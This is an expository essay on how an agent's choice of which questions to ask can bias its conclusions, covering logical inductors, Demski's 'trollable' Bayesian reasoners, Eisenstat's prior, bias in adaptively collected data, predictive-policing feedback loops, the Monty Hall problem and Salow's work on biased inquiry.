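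An agent can create clusters of correlated questions by choosing what to ask. If it asks 1,000 questions about bridges built with steel from one furnace, and nearly every answer depends on whether that steel was sound, its credences will probably look either far too pessimistic or far too optimistic. That record would be weak evidence against them, since in effect it contains one observation.

### Policies outside the guarantees

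Consider a sequence of claims, each stating that its own price on a certain day will be below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for these claims approach 80 cents, and by recurring unbiasedness the share of true claims returns to about 80 percent infinitely often. If the agent instead applies a sharp threshold, picking exactly the claims priced below 80 cents on the specified day, every claim it picks is true. The prices of those claims are still close to 80 cents, so the bias converges to −0.2.

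A softened rule that phases in just below 80 cents would also pick only true claims. Its weights must have a finite sum, because an infinite sum would contradict recurring unbiasedness. The claims are priced so close to 80 cents that the softened rule gives them almost no weight. Claims about the agent's own prices are a special case. For ordinary claims, a sharp rule and a soft one differ only in the narrow price band where the soft rule phases in, so the restriction to soft rules may not matter much in practice.

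*Questions that take too long to find.* On any given day, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems have a price of zero. Each day, a program could run through the theorems until it found one priced at zero. An agent that picked its questions this way would have a bias of −1 forever. The guarantees still hold because this search takes longer than polynomial time.

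Logical induction changes the ban on choosing questions by peeking at their answers. In mathematics the answer already follows from the question, so it's hard to separate information about one from information about the other. Garrabrant and colleagues draw the line by computation time. If a polynomial-time program can produce an endless list of true claims, the inductor eventually assigns those claims probabilities near 1, so the guarantees still hold when an agent picks questions from the list. They exclude only peeking that takes more than polynomial time.

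Logical induction doesn't guarantee that an agent will be accurate on any finite set of questions. We can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite set of days to whatever we like, and it is still a logical inductor. An agent that asks a thousand questions and then stops could therefore be badly wrong about all of them.

We also can't compute in general how long to wait for a provable claim's price to get close to $1. Suppose a program could name, for each provable claim and each margin, a deadline after which the claim's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any claim is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a day past the deadline when the price is outside the margin. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable claim eventually stays some distance below $1. Since no program can decide provability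 in general, no program can compute these deadlines.

### Late answers and missing answers

All three guarantees assume that the process eventually settles the claims on the list. If it eventually settles everything that arithmetic can prove or refute, the question policy affects only the order and timing of settlement. Every provable claim's price still ends up at $1, and every refutable claim's price at $0, even if an opponent picks the order.

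A logical inductor can learn a pattern even when the proofs arrive very late. Suppose a polynomial-time program lists a series of theorems, and the process doesn't prove the n-th one until day 2ⁿ. The inductor still learns to price the n-th theorem close to $1 by day n, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction*. This holds even if the delay grows much faster than 2ⁿ. Once enough of the early theorems have been proved, the inductor prices later ones near $1 without waiting for their proofs. An agent that keeps putting off its corrosion questions will therefore learn the pattern eventually, though it may take a very long time.

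The existence theorem allows a process that never settles the corrosion claims. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the background theory consists of exactly what the process eventually outputs, so the theory leaves a question undecided if the process skips it and its answer doesn't follow from anything else the process outputs. The three guarantees don't apply to such questions.

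The overconfident agent described earlier gave every corrosion claim a 90 percent chance of a favourable answer when the true share was 40 percent. Suppose the list of corrosion claims goes on forever, and a trader who knows the true share sells one share of each. After 1,000 sales it has taken in $900. If the process settled all those claims, the trader would owe about $400 and be $500 ahead. But the process never rules out that all 1,000 are true, in which case the trader would owe $1,000 and be $100 behind. This possible loss grows with every sale, reaching $1,000 after 10,000 sales, and exploitation requires a limit on possible losses. If the trader stops after 1,000 shares, its losses are limited, but so are its gains, so it still can't exploit an agent who never checks the claims.

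The criterion does rule out certainty about claims that the process never settles. Suppose the price of such a claim sank towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would accumulate an unlimited number of shares, each of which might still be worth a dollar. That would be exploitation, so the price can't go to zero, and by a similar argument it can't go to $1. This restriction still allows prices as different as 40 cents and 90 cents.

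Traders can also enforce relations between unsettled claims. Suppose the process establishes that each leak in a bridge has exactly one of three causes, but never establishes which one. If the agent prices the causes at 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each and gain 20 cents whatever the cause was. If the agent kept setting prices like these for new leaks, the trader would exploit the market, so a logical inductor learns to make the three prices add up to $1. This works for any number of claims and for more complicated constraints, as long as a polynomial-time program can write them down. But prices of 80, 10 and 10 cents and prices of 10, 10 and 80 cents both satisfy the constraint. On questions that the process leaves open, the criterion comes close to the old standard of coherence, under which credences have to be consistent with each other but needn't be accurate.

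The agent can still learn something about questions it doesn't investigate from the ones it does. Suppose the process establishes that any bridge that passes a certain strength test is free of corrosion. The price of "free of corrosion" then can't stay below the price of "passes the test". If the process also establishes that the bridge passes, "free of corrosion" is true under every truth assignment consistent with what has been established, even though nobody looked for corrosion. How much the agent learns this way depends on whether it ever settles the claims that connect the two subjects, and the criterion doesn't constrain that choice either.

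## Can true answers, looked up in a chosen order, mislead a careful reasoner?

Yes, someone who chooses which theorems to show a computable Bayesian can push its credence in an unsettled claim as close to 0 or 1 as they like, without showing it anything false. Abram Demski proved several versions of this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), where the "troll" is whoever picks the theorems. The simplest version is due mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

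### Halving the odds

The reasoner gives a probability to every sentence of ordinary arithmetic, and updates by Bayes' rule when it sees a theorem. Its probabilities meet three conditions:

- A program can compute them.
- They respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
- No theorem has a probability of zero, so the reasoner can update on any theorem.

It need not be certain of any theorem whose proof it hasn't seen.

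Let a be a claim the reasoner is unsure about. The troll looks for a theorem t that the reasoner would give at most an even chance if it assumed a, so that P(t | a) ≤ 1/2. The troll then shows the reasoner a proof of "a implies t", which is a theorem because any claim implies a theorem.

Suppose the reasoner starts with even odds on a, and even odds on t whether or not a is true:

| Case | Before | After seeing "a implies t" |
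|---|---|---|
| a true, t true | 25% | 33% |
| a true, t false | 25% | 0% |
| a false, t true | 25% | 33% |
| a false, t false | 25% | 33% |
| **Credence in a** | **50%** | **33%** |

The new theorem rules out only the second row, which is one of the ways a could have been true. In general,

new odds of a = P(a and t) / P(not a) = P(t | a) × P(a) / P(not a) ≤ ½ × old odds of a.

The updated probabilities still meet the three conditions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the process. Ten steps reduce even odds to 1:1,024 or lower, a credence below 0.1 percent. To push the credence up, the troll does the same to "not a". From odds of 1:1,024, twenty upward steps would raise the odds to at least 1,024:1 in favour.

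Demski also shows how the troll can insert extra theorems into any sequence of updates so that the reasoner's credence in some claims that never get settled swings forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Credence in claims that do get settled eventually stops moving, but until then it can be as wrong as the troll likes.

### Why the troll never runs out of theorems

The trick needs a theorem that the reasoner doubts, and a computable reasoner always doubts some. Suppose it didn't, so that P(t | a) was above 1/2 for every theorem t. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given a. A program could then sort sentences into two piles by computing P(s | a) for each sentence s. Every theorem would land in the "above 1/2" pile and every refutable sentence in the other. (Sentences that are neither could go in either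 pile.)

No program can sort all the sentences of arithmetic into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other. If we had such a sorter, we could write a program Q that runs it on the sentence "Q prints 1". If the sorter puts the sentence with the theorems, Q prints 0. Otherwise Q prints 1. Either way Q halts, and arithmetic can prove what it printed by tracing the steps. So the sorter has put either a refutable sentence with the theorems or a theorem with the refutable sentences.

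More computing power doesn't remove the problem as long as the reasoner remains computable, because the troll can always find a suitable t by checking the reasoner's probability for each theorem in turn.

### The reasoner's mistake, and who might be the troll

The reasoner updates correctly given its probabilities. If a is false, "a implies t" holds whatever t is. If a is true, the reasoner gave the implication only an even chance of holding. Ten such implications in a row are certain if a is false but have only a 1-in-1,024 chance if a is true, so seeing them is strong evidence against a.

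The reasoner goes wrong by treating each t as if someone had picked it without knowing whether it was a theorem. The troll picks only theorems, so it could have produced ten implications whether a was true or false. Admissible selection forbids this kind of choice, in which the selector looks at the answers first.

Learning what a claim implies can be a good reason to doubt it. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite sets. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that absurd has some reason to trust the axiom less. The troll exploits this habit of doubting a claim because of what it implies, but uses consequences that are true.

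The troll also relies on withholding relevant proofs. If it also proved "not a implies t" in the example above, the reasoner could combine the two implications to conclude t, and its credence in a would return to 50 percent.

Demski was less worried about hostile mathematicians than about "whether they are trolling themselves". An agent might investigate a conjecture by working out what follows from it, but never what follows from its negation. Each question looks fair to the agent beforehand. In the table, it gives "a implies t" a probability of 3/4, and learning that the implication holds would lower its credence in a to 1/3. It gives the implication a 1/4 probability of failing, which would prove a. Its expected credence afterwards is therefore ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½, the same as its current credence. But the agent's confidence that the question is fair is no more reliable than the confidence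 of Dawid's forecaster. Whether t is a theorem is already fixed, and an agent whose habits keep leading it to theorems it doubts will see the implication hold every time.

An agent can't just follow the troll's recipe, though. To pick t because it is a theorem, the agent would have to know that it is one, and an agent that had already updated on t would learn nothing from "a implies t". It would need a search method that finds the implications first. Demski gives no example of a natural method that does this, and he leaves open that a large class of orders may be harmless. So misleading orders exist, but we don't know how likely an agent is to end up following one.

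The main theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* covers a reasoner that updates on "t is provable" instead of on t. A troll can still drive this reasoner's credence up and down, under slightly different conditions, even though updating on provability is a step towards updating on how the information arrived.

### A prior about what gets announced

One diagnosis Demski heard was that the reasoner ignores the source of its information. If someone hands you balls from a pit, your conclusions about the colours in the pit should depend on whether that person picks the balls at random. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that builds in an assumption about the source. Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

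Every sentence is given a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. In an imagined process, Nature announces sentences one at a time, drawing each at random according to these weights. If a draw contradicts the earlier announcements under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", Nature throws it away and draws again. A sentence's prior probability is the chance that it appears anywhere in this endless sequence.

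When the reasoner sees a proof of t as its fifth theorem, it updates on "the fifth announcement was t" and then works out how the sequence is likely to continue.

The reasoner is protected because, as long as a is unsettled, Nature might announce it next, with a chance at least as large as its weight. The credence in a therefore can't fall below that weight. Nature might also announce "not a" next, so the credence can't rise above 1 minus the weight of "not a". If a has a weight of 2 percent and "not a" a weight of 3 percent, the credence stays between 2 and 97 percent until a is settled, no matter which theorems the troll shows or in what order.

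The troll's implications still have some effect. Once the troll has shown "a implies t", a becomes false if Nature draws "not t" before it draws a. The size of the effect depends on how soon Nature is likely to draw a. Suppose the troll shows ten implications, using ten unrelated theorems. Every sentence has the same weight as its negation, and we ignore all other sentences. The credence in a starts at 50 percent.

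| Weight of a compared with each of the ten theorems | Credence in a after ten implications |
|---|---|
| Ten times as heavy | 34% |
| Equal | 9% |
| A tenth as heavy | 1% |
| Negligible | 0.05% |

The troll makes only modest progress if the sentence a has a large weight, but if the weight is very small, the ten implications work about as well as they did on the ordinary Bayesian, whose probability ended up at 0.1 percent. Since the weights add up to 1, at most a thousand sentences can have a weight of 0.1 percent or more. For every other sentence, the guaranteed range is almost the whole interval from 0 to 1.

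The prior also guarantees that every credence converges, even for claims that nobody ever settles, and that the limit depends only on which sentences Nature eventually announces, not on their order. The proof uses the fact that for any sentence s, some finite set of sentences has so much of the probability that Nature will almost certainly draw s or its negation before it draws anything outside the set. Eventually, the announcements have revealed all the logical relations within that set that they ever will. After that, a new theorem linking s to a sentence outside the set hardly changes the credence in s, because s will probably be settled before that sentence is drawn.

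So two agents with Eisenstat's prior who eventually settled the same claims would end up with the same credences about everything else, even if they chose their questions by quite different policies.

This reasoner hardly learns from experience, though, because it assumes that Nature always draws from the same fixed weights. Suppose a program prints a long list of logically unrelated sentences and the first thousand all turn out to be theorems. A sensible mathematician would start to trust the program, but this reasoner's credence in the 1,001st sentence doesn't change, because earlier draws affect later ones only by ruling out contradictions. For the same reason, it can't notice that a troll is showing it only one kind of theorem, and it still expects the next announcement to be an ordinary random draw.

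Appel tried to repair this soon afterwards in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018). There, Nature also draws small programs that act as constraints. Each one reads the announcements so far and accepts or rejects a proposed next sentence within a known time limit. A program is thrown out if it rejects what has already been announced or rejects both a sentence and its negation. The surviving programs influence which sentences come next, so the reasoner could learn which constraints hold by updating on theorems. Appel calls the supporting arguments "handwaving" and reports the problem that some useful constraints eventually reject both a sentence and its negation, so the reasoner becomes nearly certain that they will stop applying one day.

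### Updating on the fact that someone showed you something

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the standard advice for dealing with a source that tells only the truth but chooses which truths to tell. In its example, a clever arguer is hired to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things, and mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The advice is to update on the arguer's choice to mention the stamp, as well as on the stamp itself.

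This works against the troll if the reasoner knows what the troll is doing. If the troll would have shown ten implications whether or not a was true, seeing them is equally likely either way, so the credence in a should stay at 50 percent.

Usually the listener doesn't know the speaker's rule and has to learn it. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski argues that a Bayesian can't do this in full generality. He considers a listener who hears a series of remarks from a speaker, and claims that the listener can't meet all four of these conditions:

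1. **Rich hypotheses.** For any list of sentences that a program can generate, the listener gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
2. **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** Given that the speaker claims X, the listener is certain of X. The speaker can leave things out but can't lie.
3. **Minimal consistency.** The listener's credences in X and in "not X" never add up to more than 1.
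4. **Computability.** A program can compute the listener's credences.

The proof sketch starts with a program that lists all the theorems of arithmetic. By the first condition, the listener gives some probability, perhaps one in a million, to the speaker reciting that list. Suppose the speaker does recite it. Each remark eliminates rival hypotheses that predicted something else, and after finitely many remarks the listener is, say, 60 percent sure that the speaker is reciting the theorems.

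For every theorem, the listener is now at least 60 percent sure that the speaker will eventually claim it. Since the listener trusts the speaker, it must be at least 60 percent sure that the theorem is true. By minimal consistency, it gives every refutable sentence at most 40 percent. Its credences therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no computable credences can do.

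The speaker in this argument doesn't have to be cleverer than the listener. It can recite so slowly that the listener easily predicts each next remark. The listener still has trouble inferring from these predictions which statements the speaker will ever make, and therefore which are true.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and argues for it informally. The proof would work with a weaker assumption than certainty that the speaker is honest, which is a strong one. If the listener were only 90 percent sure of whatever the speaker claims, it would still assign each theorem a probability of at least 0.9 × 60 = 54 percent, which is enough for the proof.

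A reader objected that the result has little to do with filtered evidence, because the trouble comes from asking the listener to reason now about everything a program will ever output. Demski replied that a Bayesian can't put this off. A Bayesian who believes a hypothesis already believes everything it implies, even if working that out would take forever. But he agreed that, as research, the result would be better framed as a limit on how far one can enrich Eisenstat's prior. That seems right, since the argument doesn't apply to Eisenstat's reasoner, which doesn't meet the first condition. This is also why that reasoner can't learn to trust the program in the example above.

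Despite this result, a listener can follow the advice if they know the selection rule or consider only a limited range of speakers. The problem can also arise without a second person. An agent's own proof search plays the role of the honest speaker, and even an agent that knows the search program can't work out everything the search will eventually prove.

A later post, *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023), offers what it calls a practical case. You follow many news sources in two rival camps without knowing how reliable each one is. Once one camp persuades you, you find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. The post asserts that forming rational opinions from such sources is intractable and sometimes impossible to compute. One commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof. The post contains neither,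 so it illustrates the 2020 argument but doesn't support it. Another commenter pointed out that readers can go beyond what the sources choose to report and read the bill, the court ruling or the scientific paper themselves. This lets readers ask their own questions, which is a good defence against someone else's filter but not against a bad question policy.

### Logical inductors can't swing forever

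Logical inductors aren't subject to the troll's theorem or the filtered-evidence argument because they aren't Bayesians of this kind. They don't update by Bayes' rule on each new theorem, and their prices for X and "not X" may add up to more than 1 on any particular day. In exchange, they can learn to trust a reliable program.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for every sentence converges to a limit, whether or not anyone ever settles the sentence. Suppose a claim's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time. After 1,000 rounds it would be at least $200 ahead, without anyone having found out whether the claim was true. Its gains would grow without limit, which can't happen against a logical inductor.

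Besides phasing its orders in gradually, the trader has to limit how many shares it holds. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit in every round but risk more each time, so its profits wouldn't count as exploitation.

This holds for every deductive process, including one run by a troll. A troll therefore cannot cause endless swings here, though it can with an ordinary Bayesian.

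But convergence permits any finite number of swings, however large. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, each trader's weight halves with each place down the list. If the buy-low, sell-high trader came 20th, their proof would cap its winnings at about $3 million. At 20 cents a round, that allows roughly 15 million swings between 40 and 60 cents. The proof gives only an upper bound, so the actual number may be far smaller.

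The inductor is better protected against a troll that tries the same thing on many claims. Suppose a polynomial-time program lists an endless series of claims, and the troll makes the price of the nth claim rise above 70 cents at some point on or after day n. By Garrabrant and colleagues' *preemptive learning* theorem, for large n the price on day n is already close to 70 cents or higher. If the troll also made the price of every claim fall below 30 cents at some point on or after day n, the price on day n would have to be close to 30 cents or lower for large n. The same price can't meet both conditions, so the troll must fail to cause at least one of the two swings for infinitely many claims on the list.

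The troll also finds it harder to keep supplying theorems that the inductor doubts. By provability induction, the inductor learns to trust any series of theorems that a polynomial-time program can list, and it then learns nothing new from "a implies t". A successful troll eventually has to find its theorems by some slower method. When Demski wrote about trolls in 2016, he hoped for a Bayesian that only a troll with more computing power could mislead, though he thought one unlikely to exist. Logical inductors come close to this, but only in the long run.

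None of this guarantees that the price of a particular claim is reliable on a particular day. An agent that must decide tomorrow can't tell whether the price has settled or is still swinging.

For a claim that stays open, even the limiting price may depend on the order of the theorems. The convergence theorem guarantees that the price has a limit, but not that every order leads to the same one. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting price of an open claim is at least C × 2^(−κ) and at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the claim, and C is a positive constant for the inductor. Like the weights in Eisenstat's prior, these bounds protect simple claims much better than complicated ones. However, Eisenstat's bounds apply from the first day, while these apply only to the limit. A troll might still influence where the limiting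 price falls between them.

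## When does the choice of questions bias the conclusion?

A count of answers is biased if the questions an agent asks are more likely to have favourable answers than the ones it doesn't ask. An average can also be biased if the answers so far affect how many more questions the agent asks. A reader who knows the agent's question policy can correct for both effects, but whoever controls the inquiry can still influence what that reader decides.

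### The size of the bias

Imagine drawing one question at random from everything the agent could have asked. Let P(asked) be the chance that the agent asked it, P(favourable) the chance that its true answer is favourable, and P(both) the chance that both hold. The *covariance* of the two is

Cov(asked, favourable) = P(both) − P(asked) × P(favourable).

It is zero if asking has nothing to do with the answer, and positive if the agent tends to ask questions with favourable answers. The favourable share among the asked questions is P(both) / P(asked), so it exceeds the overall share by

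P(both) / P(asked) − P(favourable) = Cov(asked, favourable) / P(asked).

In the strength-and-corrosion example, 65 percent of the 200 answers favour the new bridge design. If an agent asks only the 100 strength questions, P(asked) is 0.5, and P(both), the probability that a question is asked and its answer favours the new design, is 90/200 = 0.45. The covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.125. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.25, the gap between the true 65 percent and the agent's 90 percent. The gap would be the same with a million questions of each type, so asking more questions under the same policy doesn't reduce it.

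An agent's motives for choosing its questions don't bias the conclusion unless they lead it to questions whose answers are unrepresentative. An engineer who inspects the bridges nearest her office out of laziness still gets an unbiased estimate of the share that are unsound, unless nearby bridges are unusually sound or unsound.

Because the formula divides by P(asked), even a weak correlation between asking and answers matters when the agent asks only a few of the possible questions. The strength-only policy has a correlation of 0.52 between "asked" and "favourable". If the agent could ask only one question in a hundred, a correlation of 0.05 would bias the result almost as much, raising the share of favourable answers from 65 percent across all questions to about 89 percent among those asked.

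An agent can estimate this bias from its own credences by comparing its average credence for the questions it asked with its average for the whole list. Here that correctly gives 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25. But the estimate depends on credences that nobody has tested. The overconfident agent, which also gives every corrosion question 0.9, would calculate that its policy causes no bias.

### Averages that depend on earlier answers

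Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, tosses it a second time only if the first toss lands heads, and then records the share of heads. Alternatively, they could toss it a second time only if the first toss lands tails.

| Rule | Result | Chance | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Again after heads | Tails | 1/2 | 0 |
| | Heads, tails | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| | Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1 |
| | **Expected share** | | **0.375** |
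| Again after tails | Heads | 1/2 | 1 |
| | Tails, heads | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| | Tails, tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| | **Expected share** | | **0.625** |

A forecast of 50 percent is right for each of these tosses. If a thousand people follow the first rule, they will make about 1,500 tosses and get about 750 heads, so a calibration record that counts tosses will look perfect. The bias appears only when we calculate each person's share of heads and then average the shares. Half the people stop after a single tail, and each of their shares of zero counts as much as the share of someone who tossed twice.

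Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove a general formula for this bias. Let N be the number of observations, M their average and μ the true mean. The decision to make each observation comes before its result, so the expected total is μ × E[N]. The total is also M × N, so E[MN] = μ × E[N]. Since Cov(M, N) = E[MN] − E[M] × E[N],

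E[M] − μ = −Cov(M, N) / E[N].

Under the first coin rule, higher averages tend to come with more tosses. The covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tosses is 1.5, so the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125. Under the second rule, the bias is positive.

Researchers often follow something like the first rule. In an adaptive clinical trial, for example, doctors give more patients the treatments that look promising. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average result for each treatment tends to understate its true effect, under two conditions. A better record must never make the researchers less likely to pick a treatment next, and if they don't pick it, its record must not affect which other treatment they pick. The bias arises because a treatment with a lucky start gets more patients, whose results tend to pull its average back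 down, while one with an unlucky start gets few more patients to bring its average back up.

Their simplest case has two treatments and three patients. The first two patients get different treatments, and the third gets whichever did better, or the first treatment in a tie. If both treatments have a true success rate of 50 percent, the expected success rate in the data is 43.75 percent for each.

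Shin and colleagues object that this result holds only for a treatment and a stopping time fixed in advance. Stopping at a favourable moment biases an average upwards, as in the second coin rule. If someone tosses a fair coin until the first head, the expected share of heads is 69 percent. Reporting only the option that did best also biases the average upwards.

These effects can occur in the same procedure. The lil' UCB algorithm looks for the best of several options by testing the promising ones more often, with extra chances for those it has tested little. If we stop it at a fixed time, each option's average result tends to be too low. But Shin and colleagues prove that if it runs until it picks a winner, the winner's average tends to be too high, so anyone who adopts that option should expect it to do somewhat worse than its average.

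Unlike the gap in the strength-only case, this kind of bias usually shrinks as data accumulate. *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data* (2025) studies a related algorithm that chooses between two options. If one option is clearly better, the algorithm chooses it for nearly all of the T observations, and the bias in that option's average is on the order of (log T)/T. Ignoring constants, that is less than one percentage point after a thousand observations. The worse option remains hard to assess because the algorithm rarely tries it. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the leading part of the bias under several standard algorithms. The formulas apply when the algorithms are stable, which roughly means that how often they try each option is predictable.

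### Findings that justify looking in the same place

Some question policies feed on their own results. Hiring software finds out how well people perform only if the company hires them, and police discover crime only where they patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the police case with an urn of coloured balls:

1. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B.
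2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their one officer to the matching area.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls serves as the system's estimate of area A's share of all crime.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. If there are ten of each, the final share will usually be between about 30 and 70 percent. The share therefore doesn't reliably approach 50 percent, which would reflect the equal crime rates, and the starting number of balls determines how far off it is likely to be.

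Now suppose the crime rate is 10 percent in area A and 11 percent in area B. When the urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, 52.4 percent of new balls will be black (0.11 / 0.21). This raises the urn's share of black balls slightly, which makes the next balls slightly more likely to be black. Whatever the current mix, the share of black balls is higher on average among new balls than in the urn, so the process can settle only when the urn is almost entirely black. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of visits to area B goes to 100 percent, although the two crime rates barely differ.

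The urn may take a very long time to approach that limit. In this example, the ratio of black to red balls grows roughly as the number of red balls to the power 0.1, so the number of red balls must grow ten-billion-fold for the ratio to grow tenfold. On any realistic timescale, luck in the early draws matters more than the difference in crime. Larger differences take effect much sooner. An agent might choose between strength and corrosion questions in this way, adding a ball for each favourable answer. If chance gave neither subject an advantage, strength balls would outnumber corrosion balls ten to one by the time the urn held about 70 balls.

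Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, gradually removing old balls from the urn. If patrols had matched the crime rates, 57 percent would have gone to the busier of two areas, but in the simulation all of them eventually went there. Adding balls for crimes reported by residents as well, with equal weight, made the error much smaller. Their formula gives a long-run share of about 60 percent. This assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

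Every crime in the urn really happened. The error comes from comparing the number of crimes found in each area without allowing for the number of visits. Dividing crimes by visits would give rates near 10 and 11 percent, as long as officers kept visiting both areas. Ensign and colleagues propose a similar correction, which discards a larger share of an area's findings the more often officers go there.

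### What a true answer is worth

A reader who knows how the agent picked its questions can make such corrections. The Monty Hall problem shows how much this knowledge can matter. On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Should you switch to door 2?

You have a true answer to the question "what is behind door 3?", but what you can infer from it about door 1 depends on the host's rule for choosing which question to answer. Yudkowsky compares the first three rules below.

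| The host's rule | Chance of seeing a goat at door 3 if the car is behind door 1 | Same, if the car is behind door 2 | Chance that door 1 has the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat behind a door you didn't pick, tossing a coin if he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always opens door 3, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if you picked the car, tossing a coin to choose which | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
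| Always reveals a goat, but opens door 3 only if he has to | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same goat behind the same door is compatible with any conclusion from "certainly switch" to "certainly stay".

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the usual mistake in the Monty Hall problem to leaving the host's behaviour out of the set of possibilities. A contestant who thinks only about where the car might be rules out door 3 and gives each of the other two doors a probability of 1/2. The full set of possibilities also includes what the host would have done in each case.

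The simple method works if the host was equally likely to reveal the fact in every case consistent with it, as he was under the second rule. But a host who always reveals a goat can't meet this condition for both of his doors. He is certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and door 2 if the car is behind door 3, so when the car is behind door 1 he would have to be certain to open both, though he opens only one. Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds "rather infrequently" in general.

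Updating on "the host showed me this" gives a guarantee that covers all these rules. For a hypothesis H and possible messages m, the average credence after hearing a message is

Σ P(m) × P(H | m) = Σ P(H and m) = P(H).

Your expected credence afterwards therefore equals your credence beforehand. The host in the fourth row opens door 3 a third of the time, which reduces your credence in door 1 to zero. Otherwise he opens door 2, which raises it to 1/2. Your expected credence in door 1 is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as before he opened a door.

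For the same reason, a reader who knows that the agent asks only about strength won't be misled by the bridge results. This reader expects about 90 favourable answers out of 100, so getting 90 gives little reason to think better of the design. If only 80 were favourable, the reader should think worse of it, even though most answers were good.

### Trying to mislead yourself

If this guarantee holds, you shouldn't be able to steer your own evidence towards a conclusion you like. But the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this can't work on a person who knows what they are doing and responds correctly to the evidence.

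Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if, as the inquirer judges it at the start, the expected change in the evidence's support for the claim is positive. Someone who picks up a creationist book expects to find facts that look awkward for evolution. But they should already have allowed for such facts, so the book will count against evolution only if its facts are more awkward than expected, and should make evolution more credible if they are less awkward. A juror who has heard only the prosecution reasons in much the same way, because a prosecutor can find something incriminating to say about almost anyone.

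You also can't expect to raise your credence in a claim by choosing when to stop collecting evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time, and you give each possibility a credence of 1/2. You want to believe that the coin favours heads, so you keep tossing until heads are ahead of tails, which is sure to happen eventually. There is a 78 percent chance that you will stop within five tosses, with evidence that the coin favours heads, but this evidence can't raise your credence above about 57 percent. If you stop later, the result counts against the claim, sometimes heavily. For example, a result of 50 heads and 49 tails is about 240 times as likely if the coin is fair. These losses balance the gains, so the expected change in your credence is zero.

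The argument depends on what Salow calls the *access principle*, which is that you can always tell from your evidence what it does and doesn't contain. Some philosophers reject this. They hold that if you look at a red wall in good light, your evidence includes the fact that the wall is red, but that if you look at a white wall under a red lamp, you learn only that it looks red and can't tell that you have learned less.

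Salow shows how to exploit this view. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, and your credence that you are is 1/2. You ask a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if you are popular, or light it with a red lamp if you aren't, and then you look at the wall. If you are popular, you gain conclusive evidence of it and your credence rises to 1. If you aren't, you learn nothing and your credence stays at 1/2. Your expected credence is 3/4, so the inquiry is biased in your favour.

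Salow thinks it absurd that anyone could be reassured this way, and concludes that the access principle is true. Under some simplifying assumptions, he proves that the principle rules out biased inquiry, and that any exception to it would make biased inquiry possible. He accepts that some philosophers will prefer to reject the principle and allow that biased inquiry is possible. In practice, an agent can end up in the same position as the person looking at the wall through inattention alone. If it updates when good news arrives but doesn't notice when good news fails to arrive, its credence will tend to rise.

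The simplifying assumptions also matter for agents with limited computing power. Salow's proof assumes an agent that forgets nothing and knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. He leaves open whether someone could bias an *armchair inquiry*, which works out what existing evidence supports instead of gathering more. Looking up theorems is an armchair inquiry, and Demski's troll succeeds against a reasoner that lacks the logical knowledge Salow assumes.

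### When the reader doesn't know the rule

The guarantee also requires a reader to have sensible beliefs about how the questions were chosen. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and you consider the two equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and tells you, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If they chose those three tosses in advance, your credence that the coin favours heads should rise to 89 percent. If they were listing every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and your credence should fall to 6 percent.

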